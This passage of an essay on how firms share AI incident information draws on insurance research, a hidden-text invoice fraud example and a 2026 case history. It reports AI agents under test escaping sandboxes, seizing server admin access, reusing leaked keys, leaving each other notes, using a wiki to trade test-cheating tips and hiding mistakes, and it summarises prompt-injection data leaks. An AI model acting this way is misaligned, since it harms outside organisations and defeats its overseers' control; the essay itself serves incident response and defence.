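Security researchers warned about shared flaws long before AI agents. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Windows then made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the next computer was likely to run the same software. The paper adds that spare machines protect against random faults, but that an organisation needs machines of different kinds to survive an attack that could reach all the spares. In terms of the calculation above, spares help when r is close to 0 but not when it is high.

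The report's publisher, a trade association, had already sided against Microsoft in the antitrust case, though it said in the introduction that it and the seven experts had reached their conclusions independently. The reasoning doesn't depend on who published it, but the proposed remedy seems too optimistic. Geer and colleagues wanted a rule that no operating system could exceed half of the machines in a critical industry or a government, and wrote that this would make the risk of monoculture moot. But if 100 firms split evenly between two systems, a flaw in one of them could still expose 50 firms at once. Geer's 2005 column, *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, cites work by Sean Gorman that found the problem got sharply worse when one platform reached 43 per cent of the machines communicating with each other. If that is right, a limit of 50 per cent would be too high.

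r matters to insurers because they can cover many firms cheaply only if the firms don't all claim together. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) gives an example close to the one above. An insurer covers 200 firms, each with a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million, so it expects to pay $40 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is less than $6 million and a bill of $100 million is practically impossible. If a common factor, such as a newly discovered flaw in standard software, determines 30 per cent of the loss probability, the expected bill is still $40 million, but a bill of $100 million becomes a real possibility.

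*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation between systems inside a single firm, which affects how much that firm wants insurance, from correlation between firms, which affects what insurers charge. Attacks by insiders are highly correlated inside a firm but not between firms. An employee who abuses one agent's permissions may be able to abuse those of every agent at the firm, but other firms learn little about their own staff from the incident. A warning's worth to other firms depends on the correlation between firms, so the most damaging incidents aren't always the most useful to hear about.

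Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure correlation. According to Böhme and colleagues, the pair found that attack activity rose and fell together at 35 decoy computers around the world. The computers recorded attacks, not losses, so this is evidence that attackers strike many places at once, but only indirect evidence that many firms are harmed at once. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), by the same two researchers, examines when the two kinds of correlation allow an insurance market to exist.

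*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found no product that covered the risk of one AI developer's failure causing claims from many insured firms at once. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, which may differ from their contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this risk as low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but predicts that this will change quickly as firms come to depend on a few developers.

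An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the deployer. If failures were independent, a deployer could buy insurance and care less about warnings. But insurers find shared failures the hardest to cover, and those are also the failures for which another firm's warning is most informative. A timely warning also reduces the total damage, which insurance does not.

### If the developer can repair the model for everyone

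One objection is that deployers have little need to warn each other, because the developer of a shared component can fix it for everyone. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the model, or filter its inputs, for all its customers at once. The fix would also protect firms that belong to no exchange and have no security staff.

The timing formula shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose the developer repairs the flaw on day 10 of the 30-day campaign with 50 exposed firms. That repair alone saves 33 firms. A warning that lets deployers protect themselves by day 6 would save 40 firms if there were no repair, but with the repair it saves only 7 more, the firms that would have been attacked between days 6 and 10. But in the five-day campaign, a repair on day 10 saves no firms, and a warning with a one-hour sharing delay still saves 30.

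Sharing incident information among deployers matters least when the flaw is in something that one supplier controls, the supplier can fix it quickly, and customers get the fix automatically. The LiteLLM attack met most of these conditions. The Python registry removed the malicious releases within about two and a half hours, before most firms could have read a warning. But firms that had already installed the releases still needed to know that they should replace their passwords.

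Someone also has to tell the supplier. The developer of the retailer's model had no way to know that the new bank account belonged to a thief. So the objection affects where deployers should send their warnings, but gives them no reason to stay silent.

Central repair works much less well when customers must install the fix themselves. According to Geer and colleagues, the repair for the flaw that the Slammer worm used was six months old when the worm struck. They describe two groups who didn't keep up with Microsoft's mandatory repairs, which then came about every six days: ordinary users who lacked the skill, and operators of critical systems who couldn't risk a repair that broke something else. A deployer whose agents behave differently after each model update has the same reason to delay as those operators. The developer of an openly published model can't change copies that firms have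 downloaded.

Other flaws can't be fixed centrally. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so a developer can make the hidden instruction less likely to work but can't rule it out. The developer also can't undo the retailer's decision to let its agent edit bank details. Deployers have the most to gain from each other's warnings when the weakness is in permissions and missing checks, because no supplier can correct those for them.

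Relying on central repair is also risky, because a faulty update can reach every customer within minutes, just as a fix can. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a standard example of a shock that hits all agents together, and Leung and colleagues give the example of a new model version that starts to produce made-up facts in response to a certain class of prompts. Deployers might notice such a fault before the developer did, and the first to notice could warn the others to stay on the old version.

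### If firms buy from different suppliers

Another objection is that firms should share fewer components. If diversifying cuts r from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves p at 2 per cent, the chance that firm B is exposed after firm A reports an attack is 11.8 per cent. About 12 of the other 99 firms would then be exposed, instead of about 50. The table compares the number of firms harmed after A under different policies.

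| | Harmed if W = 30 days | Harmed if W = 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, r = 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Sharing with a total delay of 6 days, r = 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Sharing with a total delay of 2 days, r = 0.5 | 3 | 20 |
| No sharing, r = 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
| Sharing with a total delay of 6 days, r = 0.1 | 2 | 12 |

Diversification works better than sharing when attacks move quickly, because it is in place before they begin. In the slow campaign, even sharing with a six-day delay works slightly better than diversification. Nagaraj and Lee favour diversification more strongly, concluding that monitoring and detection cannot remove the shared part of the risk and that the only remedy is to limit dependence on any one AI model beforehand. Their proof concerns irreversible harm and assumes that no review can catch the harmful action in time. A warning from another firm can prevent the harm without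 such a review. For example, a retailer that reads about the invoice attack can prevent the loss by taking away its agent's power to edit bank details. But this doesn't help the firms that the attacker reached first.

The table overstates the benefit of diversification in one respect, because it starts from the moment when A reports an attack. Averaged over many possible flaws, the expected number of exposed firms is 2 out of 100, whatever the value of r. Diversification replaces a few large disasters with more small incidents, while sharing lowers the total. A regulator worried about 50 banks failing on the same day should therefore care most about r, but a single retailer that wants to lose less money has more to gain from warnings.

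Diversification can also raise p. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning monoculture by a quick analogy with farming, where a single crop risks total failure. For algorithms that make decisions about people, they find that using a variety has an informational advantage if the single algorithm is no better than its alternatives. The same condition matters for security because AI models differ widely in how easily attackers can manipulate them. A rule that pushed firms away from the most resistant model could leave them worse off. If p doubled to 4 per cent as r fell to 0.1, the standard deviation among 100 firms would drop from 10 to about 6.5, but the expected number exposed would double to 4.

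It is also unclear whether buying from another supplier lowers r by much, because developers train their models in such similar ways. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that training models from several suppliers on the outputs of one stronger model reduced the number of different attacks needed to break them all. Leung and colleagues add that a second supplier helps only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal". A contract with another developer helps little if nobody has tested the firm's agents on that developer's model.

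Within one firm, variety can even increase the danger. Geer's column gives the chance that at least one of y machines is infected as 1 − (1 − x)^y, where x is each machine's independent chance of infection. For a company with 5,000 machines, that chance reaches one in two when each machine's risk is only about 1 in 7,200. By the same formula, a deployer that runs two unrelated AI models, each with a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, has almost a 4 per cent chance that at least one is exposed. If either agent can reach the payment system, the firm has nearly doubled its risk. Two models reduce the risk if one has to approve what the other does, or if each has access to only part of the business.

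A firm that switches suppliers also bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other firms, which become less likely to fail at the same time as it does. Nagaraj and Lee show that firms in this position will invest too little in prevention if left to themselves. Joining an exchange is cheaper and quicker but has a similar problem, because a warning protects firms other than the one that writes it.

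The two policies also partly work against each other. Geer described the alternative to diversification as embracing monoculture, because similar machines can be managed in the same way. Firms with the same AI model, harness and connectors can share a tested defence most easily, and they are also the most likely to need it. As firms diversify, each warning applies to fewer of them and each defence needs more rework before another firm can use it.

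## What does it cost when each firm learns alone?

When firms keep their incidents to themselves, an attack that worked once goes on working at other exposed firms. Each victim pays for its own investigation, even when another firm already has the answer. Some firms find out about an attack months late, or never, because they had no reason to look. When one firm narrowly avoids harm, the others learn nothing from it and keep the same weakness.

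As a rough illustration, suppose the invoice attack reaches all 50 exposed retailers, and each loses £40,000 and spends £10,000 working out why. The thefts cost £2 million and the investigations £500,000. If the first retailer published its findings, the other 49 could run the £2,000 check instead, and the total cost of investigating would fall to £108,000, even if the warning came too late to prevent any thefts. These figures leave out the other two costs, because firms record no loss from near misses or from thefts they never notice.

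All four costs appeared in 2026, when AI models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

### Who knew what in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. Staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, switching to an openly published model after hosted ones refused the work. They also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

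The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well two of its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then looked for the answers to their test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. The dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI later published.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
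|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are breaking into Hugging Face | Suffers the intrusion, which it detects and stops that week |
| 16 July | Has not yet connected the intrusion with its tests | Discloses it, without knowing who ran the agents |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data | Still doesn't know |
| 19 July | Gets an alert about odd activity in its own research systems and sees no connection | Still doesn't know |
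| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and gets in touch | Recognises two credentials that it has already replaced |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | Works with OpenAI on a joint investigation |

Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done, and OpenAI had the records of the agents that did it. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company where the agents kept their files, but its public post mentioned neither. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July and had passed it on, OpenAI would probably have connected the intrusion to the agents three days earlier.

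That would not have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion was already over, but it might have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in another test run found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face may have had good reasons for leaving such details out of a public post. It had gone to the police, and a server that appears in an attack may belong to another victim.

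Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) says that OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. That can't be right, since OpenAI's announcement came only eight days after the intrusion ended. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found out a week or more after the first problematic behaviour, which fits the technical report.

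### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

The July intrusion followed two months of similar events inside OpenAI. In a near miss on 8 May, an agent tried and failed to get online through the package server. Within days, agents in separate runs were leaving each other notes on the server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, blocked the flaws they had found and told the software's maker, JFrog, the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents got online again through a different flaw.

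OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of detection did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Information first failed to spread within one company, and an exchange between firms can't pass on what its members haven't understood themselves.

OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's product within a day, and JFrog was the obvious company to tell. It was much less obvious who should hear that models under test would spend weeks trying to get online and would leave each other instructions. Other developers running similar tests could have used that information even if they had never installed JFrog's software.

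Hugging Face could have used it too. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project found six exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a small relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion, but the July agents also began with user credentials they had found in public. In its announcement, Hugging Face called the July attack unlike anything it had handled before and gave no sign that it knew about the events in May.

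### What other organisations found when they looked

OpenAI's initial announcement (2026) was short and preliminary. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing for details and that OpenAI had promised a report without saying when. According to Fortune, Hugging Face published a fuller, 23-page analysis on about 28 July, with contributions from OpenAI.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model had broken into the systems of an outside organisation. There were three victims, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search,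 had identified all three incidents by the second, and told the victims on 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three at first. Neither of those two had noticed anything.

The damage was limited. One model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model stole that company's credentials and used them to gain further access.

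Anthropic took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so most of the delay came from having no reason to look. Few firms would have found this problem from their own experience alone. It appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A firm that ran 10,000 similar tests would expect 0.43 such runs and, if runs were independent, would have a 65 per cent chance of seeing none. The true chance is probably higher, because four of the six runs came from a single test scenario and such failures seem to cluster. A clean record over 10,000 runs would therefore have been very weak evidence that a developer didn't have the problem.

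### One supplier's mistake at four developers

All three of Anthropic's incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. OpenAI had announced a different incident involving its models eight days before it heard from Irregular. That announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which seems to have led Irregular to check its other customers' tests.

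Meta was the next to disclose an incident, on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed that company's internal systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and that Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had the story. Irregular told Sabin that the cause was the same and that it had notified the relevant developers in late July.

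These dates are the clearest evidence of repeated harm. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April and Google's in May. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the open connection in April and closed it for every customer, Gemini would probably not have reached three real companies.

The developers' figures add up to eight victims, but the true number is lower because some developers were describing the same victim. In one test, Irregular had invented a company whose name turned out to match a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that different models attacked that domain. The organisation suffered repeated attacks for the same reason, and no developer could have seen the pattern in its own records.

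Irregular also writes that the whole issue came from a single test scenario and that it had fixed the problem before the first public disclosure. The first claim doesn't quite match Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as a single mistake that it has already fixed. All three incidents clearly involved an internet connection that should not have been there.

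### A warning that didn't prevent the next incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident four days after OpenAI's announcement. It ran the same kind of hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

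AISI discovered this through its own monitoring, not through another firm's disclosure. The monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI then began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

OpenAI's announcement had been public since 21 July, but AISI still ran its test with internet access, which it had deliberately allowed so that agents could download tools. The announcement described models escaping from a sealed environment, so it may not have seemed relevant to a test that allowed internet access by design. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of this access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

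Anthropic had more specific information. By 24 July it knew that its Mythos 5 model had published a malicious package on the real internet during a test. AISI's incident began the next day, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Neither organisation's post mentions a private warning in between. Anthropic had only just discovered the problem and had not yet told the victims, so it would be harsh to blame it for the delay. But a warning within hours could have stopped AISI's incident, while the public post of 30 July came two days after AISI had shut down its tests.

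The rates also differed widely. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five, compared with one run in 23,500 across all the Claude models Anthropic reviewed. AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, deliberately left the internet open, and gave some instructions that wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. A developer who had seen only Anthropic's figure would have badly underestimated the risk of running the test as AISI did.

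### What came out only because outsiders looked

OpenAI also had an incident that it did not disclose. In May and June its agents took over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, while *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

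Outside researchers found the posts in late August, and the story became public on 4 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the episode, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

More cases came to light after this one became public. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported the researchers' further findings on 10 September. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six other incidents from the previous six months. Wheatley reports that agents in these incidents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. Operators of the affected websites could have checked their records in June if they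 had known what to look for.

The table sets out how each case came to light.

| Whose tests | When it happened | How it came to light | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | The victim's detection, then an alert at OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | A search after OpenAI's announcement | 30 July |
| OpenAI (Irregular) | Unclear | A notice from Irregular | 4 August |
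| AISI | 25–28 July | Its own monitoring | Early August |
| Meta | Unclear | A notice from Irregular | 5–6 August |
| Google | May | A notice from Irregular | 18 September |
| OpenAI (the wiki) | May–June | Outside researchers | 4 September |

In four of the seven cases, the organisation behind the tests seems to have learned of the problem through a chain of events that began with OpenAI's announcement. This is good evidence that disclosing one incident leads to the discovery of others, though it comes from a small group of companies that share a supplier, run the same kind of test and watch each other closely. The long delays at Anthropic and Google also suggest that comparable incidents elsewhere are still undiscovered.

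### How far this applies to deployers

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, points out that the incidents at those three companies all happened in internal tests, not in customers' deployments. The models had been told to break into something, and the testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the safeguards on their commercial products would have blocked or detected the behaviour. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The incidents therefore don't show how often a deployed agent, such as one that handles a retailer's purchasing, will attack someone.

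They are more informative about how organisations find out about incidents. A deployer that shares a connector with other firms is in much the same position as Irregular's customers were, since each sees only its own part of a shared failure. It is also less able than Anthropic was to search for past incidents. Anthropic could look back to April because it had kept the traces of its test runs and had specialists who could read them. A retailer that deletes traces after 30 days could not have found an April incident in July, even with a clear warning.

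There is little evidence from actual customers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, describes users around the world losing files and whole databases to the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, despite earlier warnings from OpenAI. If that is accurate, harm recurred among deployers. But the entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and gives little information about how many firms lost data or whether they knew of each other's losses.

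### The same data leak from 2023 to 2025

A better documented case involves products that businesses were already using. Many AI assistants can show images and links in their answers. If the software loads an outside image automatically, it sends a request to someone else's server, and an attacker can use prompt injection to put private text in that request. The usual remedy is to restrict which sites the software may contact.

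Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this flaw to Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023. Microsoft fixed it in its Bing Chat assistant that June. OpenAI at first decided not to fix it in ChatGPT, but released a partial fix eight months after his report, as Rehberger described in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023). He later found the same flaw in products from Anthropic, Google and other companies.

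In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, lists 17 cases in which researchers used prompt injection to extract private data from an AI product.

| Year | Products in Willison's list |
|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT, ChatGPT plugins, Google Bard, Writer |
| 2024 | Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM, GitHub Copilot Chat, Google AI Studio, Microsoft Copilot, Slack, Mistral's Le Chat, xAI's Grok, Anthropic's Claude app for iPhone |
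| 2025, to June | ChatGPT Operator, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's connector for agents, GitLab Duo |

Most of these leaks used images or links, but a few did not. ChatGPT Operator, for example, was an agent that could be led to type private data into a web page. The list also omits some cases that Rehberger had reported, including Bing Chat. Even so, researchers kept finding much the same leak in new products for more than two years after the first public reports.

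The list suggests that telling firms about a problem is not enough. Rehberger and others published their findings, and any product team could have read them. Yet Google appears three times within ten months, in November 2023 and in April and August 2024. OpenAI also appears three times, and Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub account for four entries. If teams in the same company don't learn from each other, an exchange between companies is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

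One likely reason is that each report described a flaw in one product. A team building a different assistant had to recognise that its own way of displaying images created the same risk, and loading images automatically is a convenient default. Fixing one product also doesn't protect products built later.

The count is imperfect evidence, though, because once researchers knew about the flaw, they tested new products for it. The number of findings could therefore rise even if developers were getting better at avoiding the flaw. The list also leaves out products that avoided it from the start. Willison adds that vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, and most of the known cases were demonstrations by researchers, with no known theft. The main consequences were therefore repeated investigations and periods when customers were unknowingly exposed.

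### When companies learn from others' failures

Researchers have studied this kind of learning for longer in industries where failures are hard to hide. They typically follow many companies for years and test whether a company's failure rate falls after its own failures, its competitors' failures, or both.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines that specialised in a narrow range of operations learned mostly from their own experience. Their later accident rates fell more if their past accidents had varied causes, apparently because this variety forced them to investigate more deeply and made it harder to just blame the pilot. Airlines with a broad range of operations gained less from the variety of their own accidents and more from other airlines' experience and general improvements in technology.

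Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with the level it could be expected to aim for. Railways close to that level learned mainly from their own experience. Those doing much better or worse learned less from their own experience and more from other railways.

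*Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) studied US commercial banks, including some that nearly collapsed and recovered. It found signs that other banks' chances of survival improved after a bank failed or nearly failed, and that the effect depended on whether the troubled bank operated in the same local market. Of the four studies, this one most directly supports sharing near misses. However, a bank's collapse also removes a competitor, which can help the survivors without teaching them anything, so the result depends on how well the statistics separate learning from reduced competition.

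Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations around the world that launch rockets into orbit. Failed launches improved later performance more than successful ones did, and the benefit faded more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how much an organisation learned. Firms may therefore learn little from near misses, because events that cause little damage may attract too little attention. OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June fits this pattern.

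These findings help explain why Anthropic acted so quickly in July 2026 while many product teams ignored Rehberger's reports. Anthropic was responding to a large failure at OpenAI, a close competitor running almost the same tests. A report about images in someone else's chatbot was easier to dismiss. The railway study suggests that deployers whose agents perform about as well as expected are among the least likely to act on another firm's warning, and most deployers probably think their agents are performing that way until something goes wrong.

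None of the four studies was an experiment, so the improvements they found could have other causes. A run of accidents could lead to new rules or better equipment that make every company safer, even if no manager has studied a competitor's mistakes. The companies also had unusually good information about each other, which they could get without a competitor's help. US government investigators publish detailed reports on airline accidents, railways must report theirs to a federal regulator, and a bank failure or a rocket explosion is public almost at once. Without this kind of public information, a retailer can't learn from another retailer's doctored invoice unless somebody tells it what happened.

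## How does one firm's incident become another firm's defence?

Suppose the retailer that lost £40,000 to the doctored invoice warns other firms. A short account of the theft would help, but each firm would still have to work out whether the same thing could happen there and what to change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as a young field.

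The retailer can save other firms much of this work by turning its incident into a test. It has to preserve the evidence, find the cause, remove private data, describe the failure in general terms and write a test that reproduces it. Another firm can then run the test on its own agent and change a control if the agent fails.

### Preserving the evidence

The retailer discovers the fraud after three weeks, when some of the evidence may soon be deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which would leave the retailer nine days to ask for them. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. A retailer with such an agreement would have only its own harness's records.

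The trace is the core of the record, but an investigator can't interpret it without knowing how the retailer had set up the agent.

| Item | In the invoice case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version that read the invoice, and how much randomness it used in choosing words | The same attack may work far more or less often on another version |
| Instructions | The harness's standing instructions and the employee's request | An investigator can check what the agent had to go on when it met a change of bank details |
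| Outside material | The original invoice file | A printout would lose the white text |
| Tools | The email connector and the accounts software, with versions | Other firms can see whether they use the same ones |
| Permissions | The agent could edit supplier records and queue payments | Permissions set the limit on the damage |
| Trace | Every input, output and tool call, with times | It places the hidden sentence just before the change to the record |
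| Human actions | Who granted the permissions, and whether anyone approved the payment | A missing check needs a different remedy from a check that an employee skipped |

Most of these items appear in Ezell and colleagues' recommendations, and Axios reports that SAFE's draft rules would have members keep much the same evidence. Ezell and colleagues don't list employees' approvals separately, but these can be decisive. In the earlier case where coding agents issued commands to delete database tables, the developers had switched off the approval step, and a log of the agents' commands might not have shown that.

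A firm can't recover some of this information later. At a May 2026 NIST workshop on responding to AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity argued that investigations of agents fail unless the firm has already captured what it needs to reproduce the run. James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, said that AI infrastructure is often unlogged. Both companies sell security services, but the point follows from how agents work. If nobody recorded the model version and the developer has since replaced it, the retailer can't run the invoice through the same model again.

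Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Keeping logs longer costs more, exposes more private data to theft and can create legal risk. For an agent that can pay suppliers, the extra storage is probably worth it, because firms often discover payment fraud only when someone complains.

### Finding the cause

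Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They borrow the approach from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single one.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between jobs, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model. In the invoice case, the harness passed invisible text to the model. An investigator can confirm this from the harness's logs and change history.

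Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. The doctored invoice and the agent's permission to edit supplier records are both contextual factors. To establish them, the investigator needs the original file and a description of what each tool allowed the agent to do.

Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think as people do. The purchasing agent may have mistaken the supplier's text for an instruction from its operator, or it may have recognised the text as out of place and complied anyway. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This can help distinguish the two errors, although the written reasoning doesn't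 always match how the model reached its decision.

Sorting the causes helps because different parties can fix them. The harness's supplier can strip out invisible text, the retailer can withdraw the permission, and the model's developer can train it to resist such instructions.

The retailer could show how the causes combined by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to the events that had to happen together. The thief got the money because the agent read the hidden sentence, followed it, had permission to change the record and faced no check before the payment went out. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the theft. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a 2024 study by Mylius that used language models to suggest causes for such trees from incident reports.

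The retailer can check its tree by experiment. It sets up a copy of the agent with a dummy accounts system, feeds it the invoice several times, and then repeats this with one thing changed. If the agent still changes the bank details after the retailer has deleted the white text, the text wasn't the cause.

Outsiders can rarely investigate so thoroughly. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden instructions or had recognised them and complied. They would have needed the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. Without that information, a firm with a similar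 assistant knows what attackers can do but not whether Microsoft's remedy would work on its own product.

### When hosted models refuse to help

One person can read the trace from a single invoice in an afternoon. Hugging Face had far too many recorded events for that after the July 2026 intrusion, so its staff used AI agents to analyse them. They first tried leading models hosted on their developers' servers. The analysis required sending these models many real attack commands, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

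Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on its own machines. It reports that the agents took hours, rather than the usual days, to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other firms to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they have an incident, but says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

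That advice is harder for a small firm to follow, since large models need expensive hardware and someone who can operate it. A commenter on the announcement claimed that four small desktop AI computers can run GLM-5.2 well enough for this work, but gave no results. A firm without such equipment could make an arrangement beforehand with a security company that has it, or ask its model developer how to get access for an investigation.

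Using any model to read a trace is also risky. The retailer's trace contains the hidden instruction, and a model that analyses the trace might follow that instruction. The retailer should therefore not give that model access to its accounts software or email.

### Removing private data without losing the lesson

The retailer's record contains supplier names, prices, bank details, employees' names and possibly passwords. Ezell and colleagues recommend that firms include redacted logs in an incident report and keep the full logs for investigators who ask for them.

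Blacking out everything sensitive could make the record useless. If the retailer deletes both account numbers, a reader can't see that the agent replaced one with the other. The retailer can avoid this by using consistent placeholders, such as "Supplier A" for the real supplier, "Account 1" for its account and "Account 2" for the thief's. Apart from the account number, the hidden sentence should keep its exact wording and position on the page, because the model's response may depend on them.

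Redaction will sometimes miss a secret, as Cloudflare's experience with keys in old support cases suggests. The retailer should replace any password or access token that appears in the trace before sharing even a redacted copy. It should also run the redacted invoice through its test system again. If the attack no longer works, the redaction has removed something the attack depended on.

### Describing the failure and writing the test

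A description can be too narrow or too broad to help. "A supplier's invoice contained white text with new bank details" might not alert a travel company whose agent reads hotel bookings. "Our agent suffered a prompt injection" applies to almost everyone and doesn't suggest what to change. A better description sets out conditions that another firm can check:

- The agent reads documents from people outside the firm.
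- It can change where money goes.
- No person or separate program confirms the change before the next payment.

The travel company can check its own agent against these in a few minutes. If all three apply, it should run the test.

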